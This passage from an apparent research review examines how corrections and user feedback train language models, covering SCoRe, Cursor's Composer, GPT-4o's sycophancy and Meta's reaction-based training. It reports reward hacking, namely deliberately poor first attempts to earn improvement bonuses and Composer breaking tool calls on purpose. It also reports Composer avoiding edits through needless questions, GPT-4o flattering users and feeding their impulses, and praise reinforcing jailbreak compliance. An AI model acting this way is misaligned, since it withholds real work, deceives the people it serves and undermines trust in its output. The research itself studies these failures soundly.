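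The corrections also have to be right. In another experiment, the researchers made easy-to-generate "errors" by naming a quantity from later in the solution and then going back. Some of these "errors" were valid steps, since several steps can often come in any order. The method still worked well at a rate of 0.1, with an average accuracy of 95.5%, but accuracy dropped to 74.6% at 0.5. Masking didn't help (73.1%), presumably because the model still learned to write the marker after valid steps. A user who objects to a correct answer supplies the same kind of training text.

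### Rewarding the second attempt

A developer can let the model write both the first attempt and the revision and reward the result, instead of training it to imitate existing corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH problems. After the first attempt, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any, using the same instruction whether the attempt was right or wrong.

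Before training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because the model corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%. Such a model can gain 11.2 points on second attempts simply by repeating its first answers.

Ordinary reinforcement learning led to much the same result. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't widen, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it. On the training problems, this gets as much reward as learning to correct a wrong answer. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that Kumar and colleagues' training asks for a second attempt without checking whether the first succeeded, which gives the model a strong incentive to repeat its first answer.

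*MM-ReCoder* (2026) found the same behaviour in a model trained to write code that reproduces a chart. When training rewarded only the second attempt, the model repeated its first solution in 46.9% of cases, and only 3.4% of the charts improved.

The method of Kumar and colleagues, called SCoRe, has two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. Copying can then bring second attempts up to the level of the original first ones, but any further gain has to come from repairs. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus for improvement,

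bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. A repair earns α, spoiling a right answer costs α, and leaving the result unchanged earns nothing extra.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| The same, with pairs of two right answers added | 55.0% | 55.0% |
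| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

In the third row, the model stopped correcting altogether, and no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The old data also made imitation less effective. As training went on, the model became better at repairing the original model's errors but worse at repairing its own.

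SCoRe improved first-attempt accuracy by 7.4 points, so the model didn't learn to err first. First-attempt accuracy was the same with or without the bonus, though training on single attempts gave slightly better first answers than SCoRe. On programming problems, SCoRe raised second-attempt accuracy from 56.7% to 64.6%, while first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%. That drop amounts to about two problems, which is too small to suggest deliberate mistakes.

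### When a mistake pays

A bonus for improvement can in principle reward errors. Suppose the first attempt has weight w and the second has weight 1, so that

total reward = w × r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁).

The table uses α = 2.

| First attempt | Second attempt | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
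| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With w = 1, a mistake followed by a correction scores 3 points and a correct first answer that is kept scores 2, much as the virtual dog earned more by detouring through the garden than by going straight home. The correct first answer scores the same as the corrected mistake when w = α, and higher when w is above α.

SCoRe has w = 1, and Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, so its total reward favours a mistake that the model can reliably repair. One likely reason the model didn't exploit this is that SCoRe computes the reward for each attempt separately, as *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes. If that description is right, the first attempt gets credit only for r₁, and the bonus can't encourage a bad first attempt.

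Repairs were also unreliable. SCoRe fixed only 14.5% of its wrong first attempts, so with α = 2 a wrong first attempt earned about 0.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for a right one. But these were mostly problems that were hard for the model. It could repair a deliberate error on an easy problem far more often, so the low repair rate may not keep discouraging deliberate errors as models improve.

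*MM-ReCoder* reports that the incentive did take effect. When the researchers added an improvement bonus with a weight of only 0.1, the model began to write extremely poor first attempts, which left more room for improvement. This fits the formula if the first attempt received no reward of its own, since with w = 0 any bonus gives a repaired mistake a higher reward than an answer that was right the first time. The final method first trained only the second attempt, then both.

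Cho, Kang and colleagues warned about the same exploit, but their own reward doesn't rule it out. For two attempts it is

total reward = 0.5 × r₁ + (r₂ − r₁).

Keeping a right answer earns 0.5 and repairing a wrong one earns 1, which gives the model an incentive to make mistakes and then fix them. The method nevertheless improved first answers as well as repairs. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B fixed only about one in 40 of its wrong programs, and it would have to fix more than half for mistakes to earn more on average than right first answers. Raising the factor from 0.5 to 1 removes the incentive, because the first answer's score, r₁, then cancels and only the final result counts.

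*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, by Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), balances its rewards more carefully. Their model answers, argues against its own answer, judges that argument and then answers again. It earns 1 point for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for a right judgement, for a total of 2.4. If the first answer and the argument against it are both wrong, a right final answer counts double, so the total can still reach 2.4. If the first answer is wrong but the argument against it is right, the total is at most 1.4. A model that starts with a wrong answer can therefore earn as much as one that starts with a right answer, but never more. The scheme also subtracts 0.5 when the model abandons a right answer or rejects a valid objection.

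### Where SCoRe collapsed

Cho, Kang and colleagues also tried SCoRe's first stage on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the reward fell to zero and training collapsed. When this model's second answer was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The researchers think training collapsed because the penalty for changing the first attempt also held back changes to the second. If the model produces both in nearly the same way, training can't improve the second while keeping the first fixed. Two further tests support this explanation. Training didn't collapse when the researchers removed the penalty, or when they kept it but first fine-tuned the model to write two different answers.

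### Recovering from an error

A model can repair its errors more often without making fewer of them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured only whether models recover from errors. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then checked whether the model reached the right result. For example, "The answer is 3" might appear after the question "What is 1 + 1?" in the user's message, or as the start of the model's reply.

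The measure is one minus the ratio of the model's success rate on its "own" errors to its success rate on the user's. If a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own answer, the result is 65%. The average for 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. These models could often correct an error but didn't when it appeared in their own text.

Tsui attributes this to the training text. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical answer contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In the two largest datasets written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 to 170 of them. When he fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples with such corrections, the gap shrank by 76.0%. Reasoning models already had little or no gap.

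He used LoRA, which had failed in the experiments of Ye and colleagues, probably because their starting models had not been trained on any corrections. Llama had been trained on a wide range of text and may have needed only a prompt to use what it had learned. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the gap by 89.3%.

Tsui supplied the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use. He also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, and may not have known the right answer for the rest.

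A more recent pilot found no reliable benefit from training on corrections. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) cut off wrong solutions by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B after the error. A copy of the model then wrote the rest, with access to a worked solution and a repair instruction. The researchers kept the continuations that reached the right answer and made sense on their own, and trained only on these, which in effect masked the errors.

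These correction examples replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the updates in a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that sees the solution. Models trained on more of the examples were better at predicting corrections to new problems. But all three versions did worse than the model trained without the examples when they had to continue from an error by themselves. Compared with no training, training on corrections alone also lowered average scores on five competition tests, by 7.25 points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger.

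One possible reason is that predicting a correction is easier than starting one. The prediction test shows the model the preceding words of the correction, whereas a model writing freely has to start the correction itself. The pilot was small, with 25 and 20 test questions, and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them. It gives good reason to test recovery directly, but it can't rule out that corrections help models with more room to improve.

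### After the wrong step or after the whole answer

Users normally complain after the whole answer, while the corrections in Ye and colleagues' training text come immediately after the wrong start. Ye and colleagues argue for correcting early because the model doesn't continue from an error and nobody has to ask it to check. Early correction also leaves less bad text to imitate. If step 3 of a ten-step solution is wrong, unmasked training includes only the wrong start when the correction is immediate, but includes the whole step and up to seven more that depend on it when the correction comes at the end.

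An error is easier to mask when the correction comes late, because the developer can exclude the entire first answer. When the correction comes early, someone has to find exactly where the error begins and ends.

Going back soon after an error isn't enough by itself. In one test, Ye and colleagues took a model trained on error-free text and, without retraining it, used a separate detector to check each step. The model retried any step in which the detector found an error. This raised accuracy on one set of hard problems from 78% to only 80%, whereas training on corrected errors raised it to 95%. A perfect detector helped much more, so the small gain was partly due to imperfect error detection, even though the detector was 99% accurate overall.

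These experiments compare early correction with error-free text or with repeated tries, not with the same corrections placed at the end. The gains can't be compared with SCoRe's because the models and problems differ. A developer could move a user's correction forward by cutting the faulty answer at the error and continuing with the correction. Qiu and Agarwal built their examples similarly, but their models didn't recover more reliably.

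## Assistants retrained on what users accept, reject and complain about

Companies that run an assistant can retrain it on its users' reactions within hours. The code editor Cursor does this with its models Tab, which proposes a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Penalties for rejected suggestions seem to have worked as intended in Tab, but penalties for bad work also led Composer to avoid the work more often, in two ways.

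### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, handling over 400 million requests a day. Bad suggestions distract people, so it is sometimes better to show nothing. According to Jain, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model in 2022 to score each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used policy-gradient training to make Tab itself produce fewer bad suggestions.

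Let a be the reward for an accepted suggestion and b the size of the penalty for a rejected one, with 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

a × p − b × (1 − p) = (a + b) × p − b.

This is positive when p is greater than b / (a + b). Cursor's example of 0.75 and −0.25 gives a threshold of 25%. Doubling the penalty to 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.5 / 1.25, or 40%.

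| Reward for acceptance (a) | Penalty for rejection (b) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 25% |

Only the ratio of a to b matters, which is why the first and last rows have the same threshold. The 3:1 ratio in Cursor's example just means that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones, though it happens to match some of the advice given to teachers. A company whose users find interruptions more annoying should choose a lower ratio.

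Jain reports that the new version of Tab makes 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old version made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new version makes 790 suggestions in the same situations, and programmers accept about 303 and reject 487. They accept about as many suggestions as before and reject 30% fewer.

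Staying silent more often probably can't explain all of this. If the new version had simply withheld 210 suggestions that programmers would have rejected, the acceptance rate would have risen by 27%, but a real filter would also have withheld some suggestions that programmers wanted. The remaining suggestions must therefore have become better or at least easier to accept, for example because they were shorter. Jain says that the actual reward takes the size of a suggestion into account but doesn't give the formula. Programmers can also accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, so acceptance is an imperfect measure of usefulness.

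### How penalties taught an agent to avoid the work

Cursor's Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code by calling tools. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described how Cursor retrains it on users' reactions and reported two unwanted effects.

The first arose because Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since discarded examples never brought a penalty.

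Suppose a successful attempt gets a reward of +1 and a failed one −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, the average reward for a real attempt is −0.6. Broken calls are left out of training, which has the same effect in the plain policy-gradient rule as a reward of zero. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely, and some of their probability goes to broken calls. On a task with an 80% success rate, the average reward for a real attempt is +0.6, so real attempts become more likely. With these rewards, a broken call scores better than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

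This is the same threshold rule as in Tab, except that the model makes a broken tool call instead of staying silent. Cursor wanted Tab to stay silent when it was unsure, but a broken tool call is useless to a programmer who has asked for a piece of work.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. If avoiding the task costs c, an attempt is worthwhile when

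p > (b − c) / (a + b).

When a and b are both 1, the threshold is 50% if avoidance has no penalty, 25% if its penalty is 0.5, and zero if its penalty is the same as for failure.

The second effect was harder to fix because the behaviour is sometimes right. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so penalising every question as heavily as a failed edit would be a mistake. With c = 0.4 in the same example, the agent should ask when its chance of success is below 30% and otherwise make the edit.

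Jackson and colleagues say that the incentive never reversed because of a quirk in the reward function, and that the share of requests leading to edits would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. Under the threshold rule, the agent should still make the edits it is confident about. It would stop making even those if the reward function penalised bad edits but didn't reward good ones, because a would be 0 and the threshold would be b / b, or 100%. Cursor doesn't describe the quirk, so this is only a guess at what happened. The company noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the amount of editing.

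In both cases disapproval reinforced a way of avoiding judgement, but not the bad work. Psychologists would call this negative reinforcement, as when a pupil misbehaves more often because it gets him out of arithmetic. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke its tool calls "deliberately", but the update can produce this behaviour without any plan or dislike of penalties. The model only has to break a call by chance sometimes and lose more reward when it does something else.

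### What Cursor measured

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users, a procedure known as an A/B test.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

If these are relative changes, there were about 969 dissatisfied messages after the update for every 1,000 before it. The improvement is modest, and the post gives neither the number of users nor a margin of error. An agent could also improve the first two figures by editing only when a task is easy, so interpreting them also requires the share of requests that lead to an edit. All the figures for Tab and Composer come from the company that sells both products.

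Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks succeed less easily in real use than in a simulation, because users who want something done will object, and each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This is plausible when users can see the fault and their complaints reach the training data. But Cursor had removed the broken calls from the data before training, and users may see a clarifying question as good service.

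### Fresh feedback and longer tasks

Composer's training cycle takes about five hours, somewhat longer than Tab's. Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests whether the new version has become worse before releasing it. Users normally react within an hour of an edit.

The speed keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say that even with on-policy data the signal is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress. Older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, training on a week of stored complaints about unrequested edits could keep making the agent more cautious after it had stopped making such edits.

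Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users returning only every few hours. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. However, each judgement will have to cover hundreds of steps.

Cursor's announcement of a later version, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, gives the example of an agent that calls an unavailable tool. The agent gets the message "Tool not found", continues with valid calls and may well finish the task. One error among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward. If the run succeeds, the plain policy-gradient rule makes every step in it more likely, including the wrong call.

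Comparing runs with and without the error should correct this over many runs, but slowly. Suppose runs succeed 80% of the time without the error and 79% with it, and earn +1 for success and −1 for failure. It would take about 13,000 runs of each kind for the difference in average reward to reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for telling an effect from chance.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added feedback at the step that went wrong. If the model calls an unavailable tool, for example, Cursor inserts a hint just before the faulty call, such as a reminder listing the available tools. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint. This adjustment applies only to the faulty turn, while the ordinary reward still covers the whole run.

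The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) explains as a measure of how far the model's original prediction strayed from the teacher's. One common form of it is

divergence = sum over options of [ π_student × log( π_student / π_teacher ) ].

Some invented numbers show how it works:

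| | Missing tool | Right tool | Anything else | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint, before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Without the hint, after some training | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| With the hint (teacher) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 |

A plain penalty would also have made the agent less likely to call the missing tool, but the hint determines what the agent does instead. This can work even if the agent would seldom have chosen the right tool by itself, as long as it follows the hint.

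The method depends on finding the faulty step. That is easy when a missing tool produces an error message, but harder when the fault is a confusing explanation, which Cursor also wants to discourage. Cursor writes the hints, and according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the training took place in a simulated version of the agent's working environment, so it isn't a test of users' complaints. Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor, so we can't tell from the model's overall improvement how much the hints contributed.

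### The GPT-4o rollback

Users' approval caused a different problem in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

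OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

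Several changes that look harmless individually can do this in combination. Suppose the primary signal favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes favours the flattering answer by 0.4. The candid answer stays ahead by 0.6 with any one change and by 0.2 with any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour flattery because users give them before they know how good the advice was. If someone shows ChatGPT a business plan with a serious flaw, they may give a thumbs-down to an answer that points out the flaw and a thumbs-up to one that praises the plan. They may discover the flaw months later, when nobody connects it to the original answer. Even if flattering answers received no thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs on candid answers would make flattery more likely. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction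 much more weight.

The A/B tests before the release did not reveal the model's sycophancy. They measured clicks, direct comparisons and usage, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. A test that relies on the same kind of approval as the training can't show that the approval is misleading. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

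OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the change came from the clicks, or whether thumbs-up or thumbs-down did more harm. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

### An experiment with heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested the effect of optimising for users' approval more directly. They trained a model to predict whether a reply by the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart, which users give to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. All three also received rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

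In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. From a baseline of one heart per thousand messages, a 28% rise adds 0.28 hearts per thousand. But the chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell, with a larger drop in helpfulness at the higher weight. Too much optimisation also made the chatbot repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

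The prediction also gave low scores to some correct refusals, since people seldom give a heart to a reply that refuses their request. The training data counted every reply without a heart as a failure, so a missing heart acted as mild disapproval even when the user clicked on nothing negative. Removing unsafe examples from the data helped only a little, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage.

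A later Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), gave users' reactions a smaller role in training chatbots with invented personalities. The team used the preferences of trained annotators as the main reward because users' reactions remained noisy after extensive filtering. They tried predicting several reactions, including thumbs-down, but used only two, thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, and only to select examples for the model to imitate. They describe using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

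### How often users complain

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, put the share of people who ever click a feedback button at 1–3% and note that these users tend to have extreme opinions. Researchers therefore also look for approval and disapproval in what people write during a conversation.

Estimates of the ratio of negative to positive feedback differ widely. Wang and colleagues used a dataset of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4 had judged users' satisfaction. GPT-4 identified dissatisfaction in 11.96% of conversations and satisfaction in 5.04%, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. Jin and colleagues had earlier found a ratio of about 21 to 1 in the collection this dataset comes from, but they counted messages instead of conversations and used a broader category of disapproval.

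OpenAI's study of ChatGPT found the opposite. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), users' next messages showed satisfaction over four times as often as dissatisfaction by the middle of 2025. The ratio of positive to negative was highest in conversations where people expressed themselves, and lowest in those about multimedia and technical help. But Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI checked its automatic classifier on only 149 conversations, and that the people who labelled their quality hardly agreed, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

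Part of the difference may be real, since the models improved and the users differed. Much of it probably comes from what each classifier counts as approval. None of these ratios is likely to apply elsewhere, so a developer who wants to correct for an excess of complaints should measure the ratio in their own data.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* draws partly on 109 conversations in which researchers hand-labelled every user message after the first. Complaints were common in later messages and praise was rare. In WildChat, 85 of the 86 messages they labelled from the fifth turn onwards contained some feedback. However, they counted rephrased requests and requests for more detail as negative, so a user who was only refining an answer would appear dissatisfied. When GPT-4o-mini sorted the same messages into praise, complaint or neither, its labels matched theirs only 55% of the time.

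### What users complain about

Refusals seem to explain few complaints. They made up less than 3% of replies in every group the researchers examined, and were about as common in replies users praised as in those they complained about. The researchers conclude that most complaints come from unsatisfactory answers. Unclear requests may also contribute. In LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare chatbots, the requests that led to complaints were of slightly lower quality than average, but this was not the case in WildChat.

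The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. The researchers read them and found that users often praised a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, many of the praised replies came from attempts to get around a model's safety training, and the praise encouraged the model to continue. A developer who rewards every praised reply would reinforce compliance with such requests.

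Some complaints are justified but apply only to the person who made them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Training the model to answer the original request with a vegan recipe would make its answers worse for most other people. A language model judged that 47.9% of the complaints in the study's real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the judgments they checked.

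### Whether training on complaints helps

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* also tested several ways to train on complaints. One used KTO, which trains on separate approvals and disapprovals, to encourage praised replies and discourage criticised ones. The others had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for a weaker model to imitate. The table shows results for Vicuna-7B with data from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users.

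| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised replies | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that take the complaint into account | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Taking the complaints into account gave the best result on one test and the worst on the other. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. The new answers came from a stronger model, so any gain over the untrained model could reflect the stronger model's ability rather than the users' feedback.

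*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) argues that evaluations like these underrate complaints. The researchers inserted errors, such as a reversed condition in a program, into good answers and asked two models to improve the answers with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often the models fixed the error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
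|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a complaint alone helped, and instructions helped the weaker model most. With complaints from real conversations, the share of problems fixed rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

The researchers then selected the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked another language model to judge which answer was better. With real complaints, the judge chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. It often preferred improvements in style. A benchmark that relies on such a judge could therefore show no gain, or even a loss, when a model has stopped making the mistakes that users complain about.

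This weakens the negative results of the earlier study but doesn't overturn them. The September researchers changed answers without training any model, and their check of whether a revision had fixed a real complaint agreed poorly with human reviewers (0.24, where 0 is chance). Agreement was 0.81 for the inserted errors, so the evidence that feedback helps is stronger for those errors.

DRIFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, has so far produced the clearest gains from training on complaints. It uses DPO with the criticised reply as the rejected response. The preferred response is a new answer that the model being trained writes when given the complaint and an instruction to improve. In each round, the updated model writes new preferred answers, while the criticised replies stay the same.

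Wang and colleagues compared this with two other ways of building pairs, using two sizes of Qwen2.5 and about 4,000 examples for each method. They first trained all the models briefly on 491 pairs in which a revision had turned a complaint into satisfaction. The table gives WildBench scores after one round.

| Method | Preferred response | Rejected response | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
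|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| SPIN | Praised reply | New answer | 42.9 | 47.2 |
| IterDPO | New answer, complaint visible | New answer, complaint hidden | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| DRIFT | New answer, complaint visible | Criticised reply | 51.1 | 58.4 |

SPIN got even worse in the second round, while DRIFT kept most of its gains. In a longer run with the smaller model, DRIFT reached 52.5 in the fourth round and then fell to 51.2. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark judged by a language model, DRIFT's answers won more often than those of the untrained models. Correcting for answer length removed much of that advantage, and in the comparison with 4,000 examples it left DRIFT slightly below the models that had received only the initial training.

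SPIN and DRIFT differ in whose answers they favour as well as in the feedback they use, so the WildBench scores alone don't show that models learn more from complaints than from praise. Older versions of ChatGPT wrote both the praised and the criticised replies. SPIN trains Qwen to prefer ChatGPT's answers to its own, and DRIFT does the reverse. If Qwen's answers were usually better, SPIN would do harm and DRIFT would help even if the users' reactions had been random.

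A second experiment by Wang and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible. They applied DRIFT to UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated the answers and no user had complained. After one round, scores rose by 2.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, compared with 2.4 and 3.3 with real complaints. To find out what the complaints add, researchers could run DRIFT once with criticised replies and once with replies by the same ChatGPT models that nobody criticised. They would also have to count how often the faults users complained about appear in the model's first answers, which a general benchmark score doesn't measure.

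## Corrections given to an assistant during a conversation

When a user corrects an assistant during a conversation, the model's parameters stay the same, though a developer may train on the correction later. The correction affects the next answer by becoming part of the context, the text the model continues, which also contains the faulty answer. Models tend to continue patterns in their context, so the faulty answer can make the error more likely while the correction makes it less likely. A correction that names the error, such as "don't write October 7", also adds another copy of the unwanted words.

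An example with invented numbers shows how these effects could combine. Suppose an assistant wrongly puts the month first in 60% of its lists, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that each such list already in the conversation multiplies the odds of another by 2.7, and that a correction divides them by 7.4.

| What the conversation contains | Chance that the next list has the month first |
|---|---|
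| Only the request | 60% |
| One faulty list | 80% |
| One faulty list and a correction | 35% |
| Three faulty lists | 97% |
| Three faulty lists and a correction | 80% |
| A new request that includes the correction | 17% |

After three faulty lists, correcting the assistant lowered the chance of the error from 97% to 80%, compared with the same conversation without the correction. The error was still more likely than at the start, so a user could easily conclude that the correction backfired. Most of the available experiments don't compare conversations with and without a correction. They vary the errors in the context and include no corrections.

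### New errors after old ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

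Even with a constant accuracy of 99% per step, a model would have only an even chance of getting 69 steps in a row right. The models did worse than that because their accuracy at each turn fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline came from new mistakes rather than wrong totals carried forward.

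Either the length of the conversation or the errors in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Some models did worse than at the start even when all the earlier answers were right, which shows that length alone can lower accuracy. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

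Larger models lost less accuracy as conversations grew longer, and those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history contained no errors. Errors in the history still made larger models less accurate. This may be because models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another. The same ability lets a model pick up a new task from a few correct examples.

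Writing out their reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Reinforcement learning may also have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work. They read failed agent attempts that another group had annotated, and estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, since a repeated mistake may result from the earlier mistake in the agent's context or from the same misunderstanding both times.

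### Repeating the same mistake

Self-conditioning makes a model more likely to err in general. Other experiments tested whether a model repeats the particular mistake in its context, which is closer to a user's complaint that the assistant keeps doing the same thing. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations in two ways. Either the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question, or the assistant appeared to have already answered wrongly one or more times and the user simply asked again.

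On 43 geometry problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37% after wrong answers from the assistant and 39% after a wrong suggestion from the user. On programming problems, their accuracy fell by 36% after five faulty solutions from the assistant and 45% after a suggestion from the user.

Nam and colleagues tested seven smaller models on four-option, graduate-level science questions to see which wrong answers they gave. They inserted one of the three wrong options at random. If the models had ignored it, about a third of their own wrong answers would have matched it by chance. The table shows the percentage that matched.

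| Model | Assistant wrong 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | User suggests wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 45 | 94 | 98 | 35 |
| Gemma2-9B | 70 | 90 | 99 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58 | 65 | 75 | 89 |
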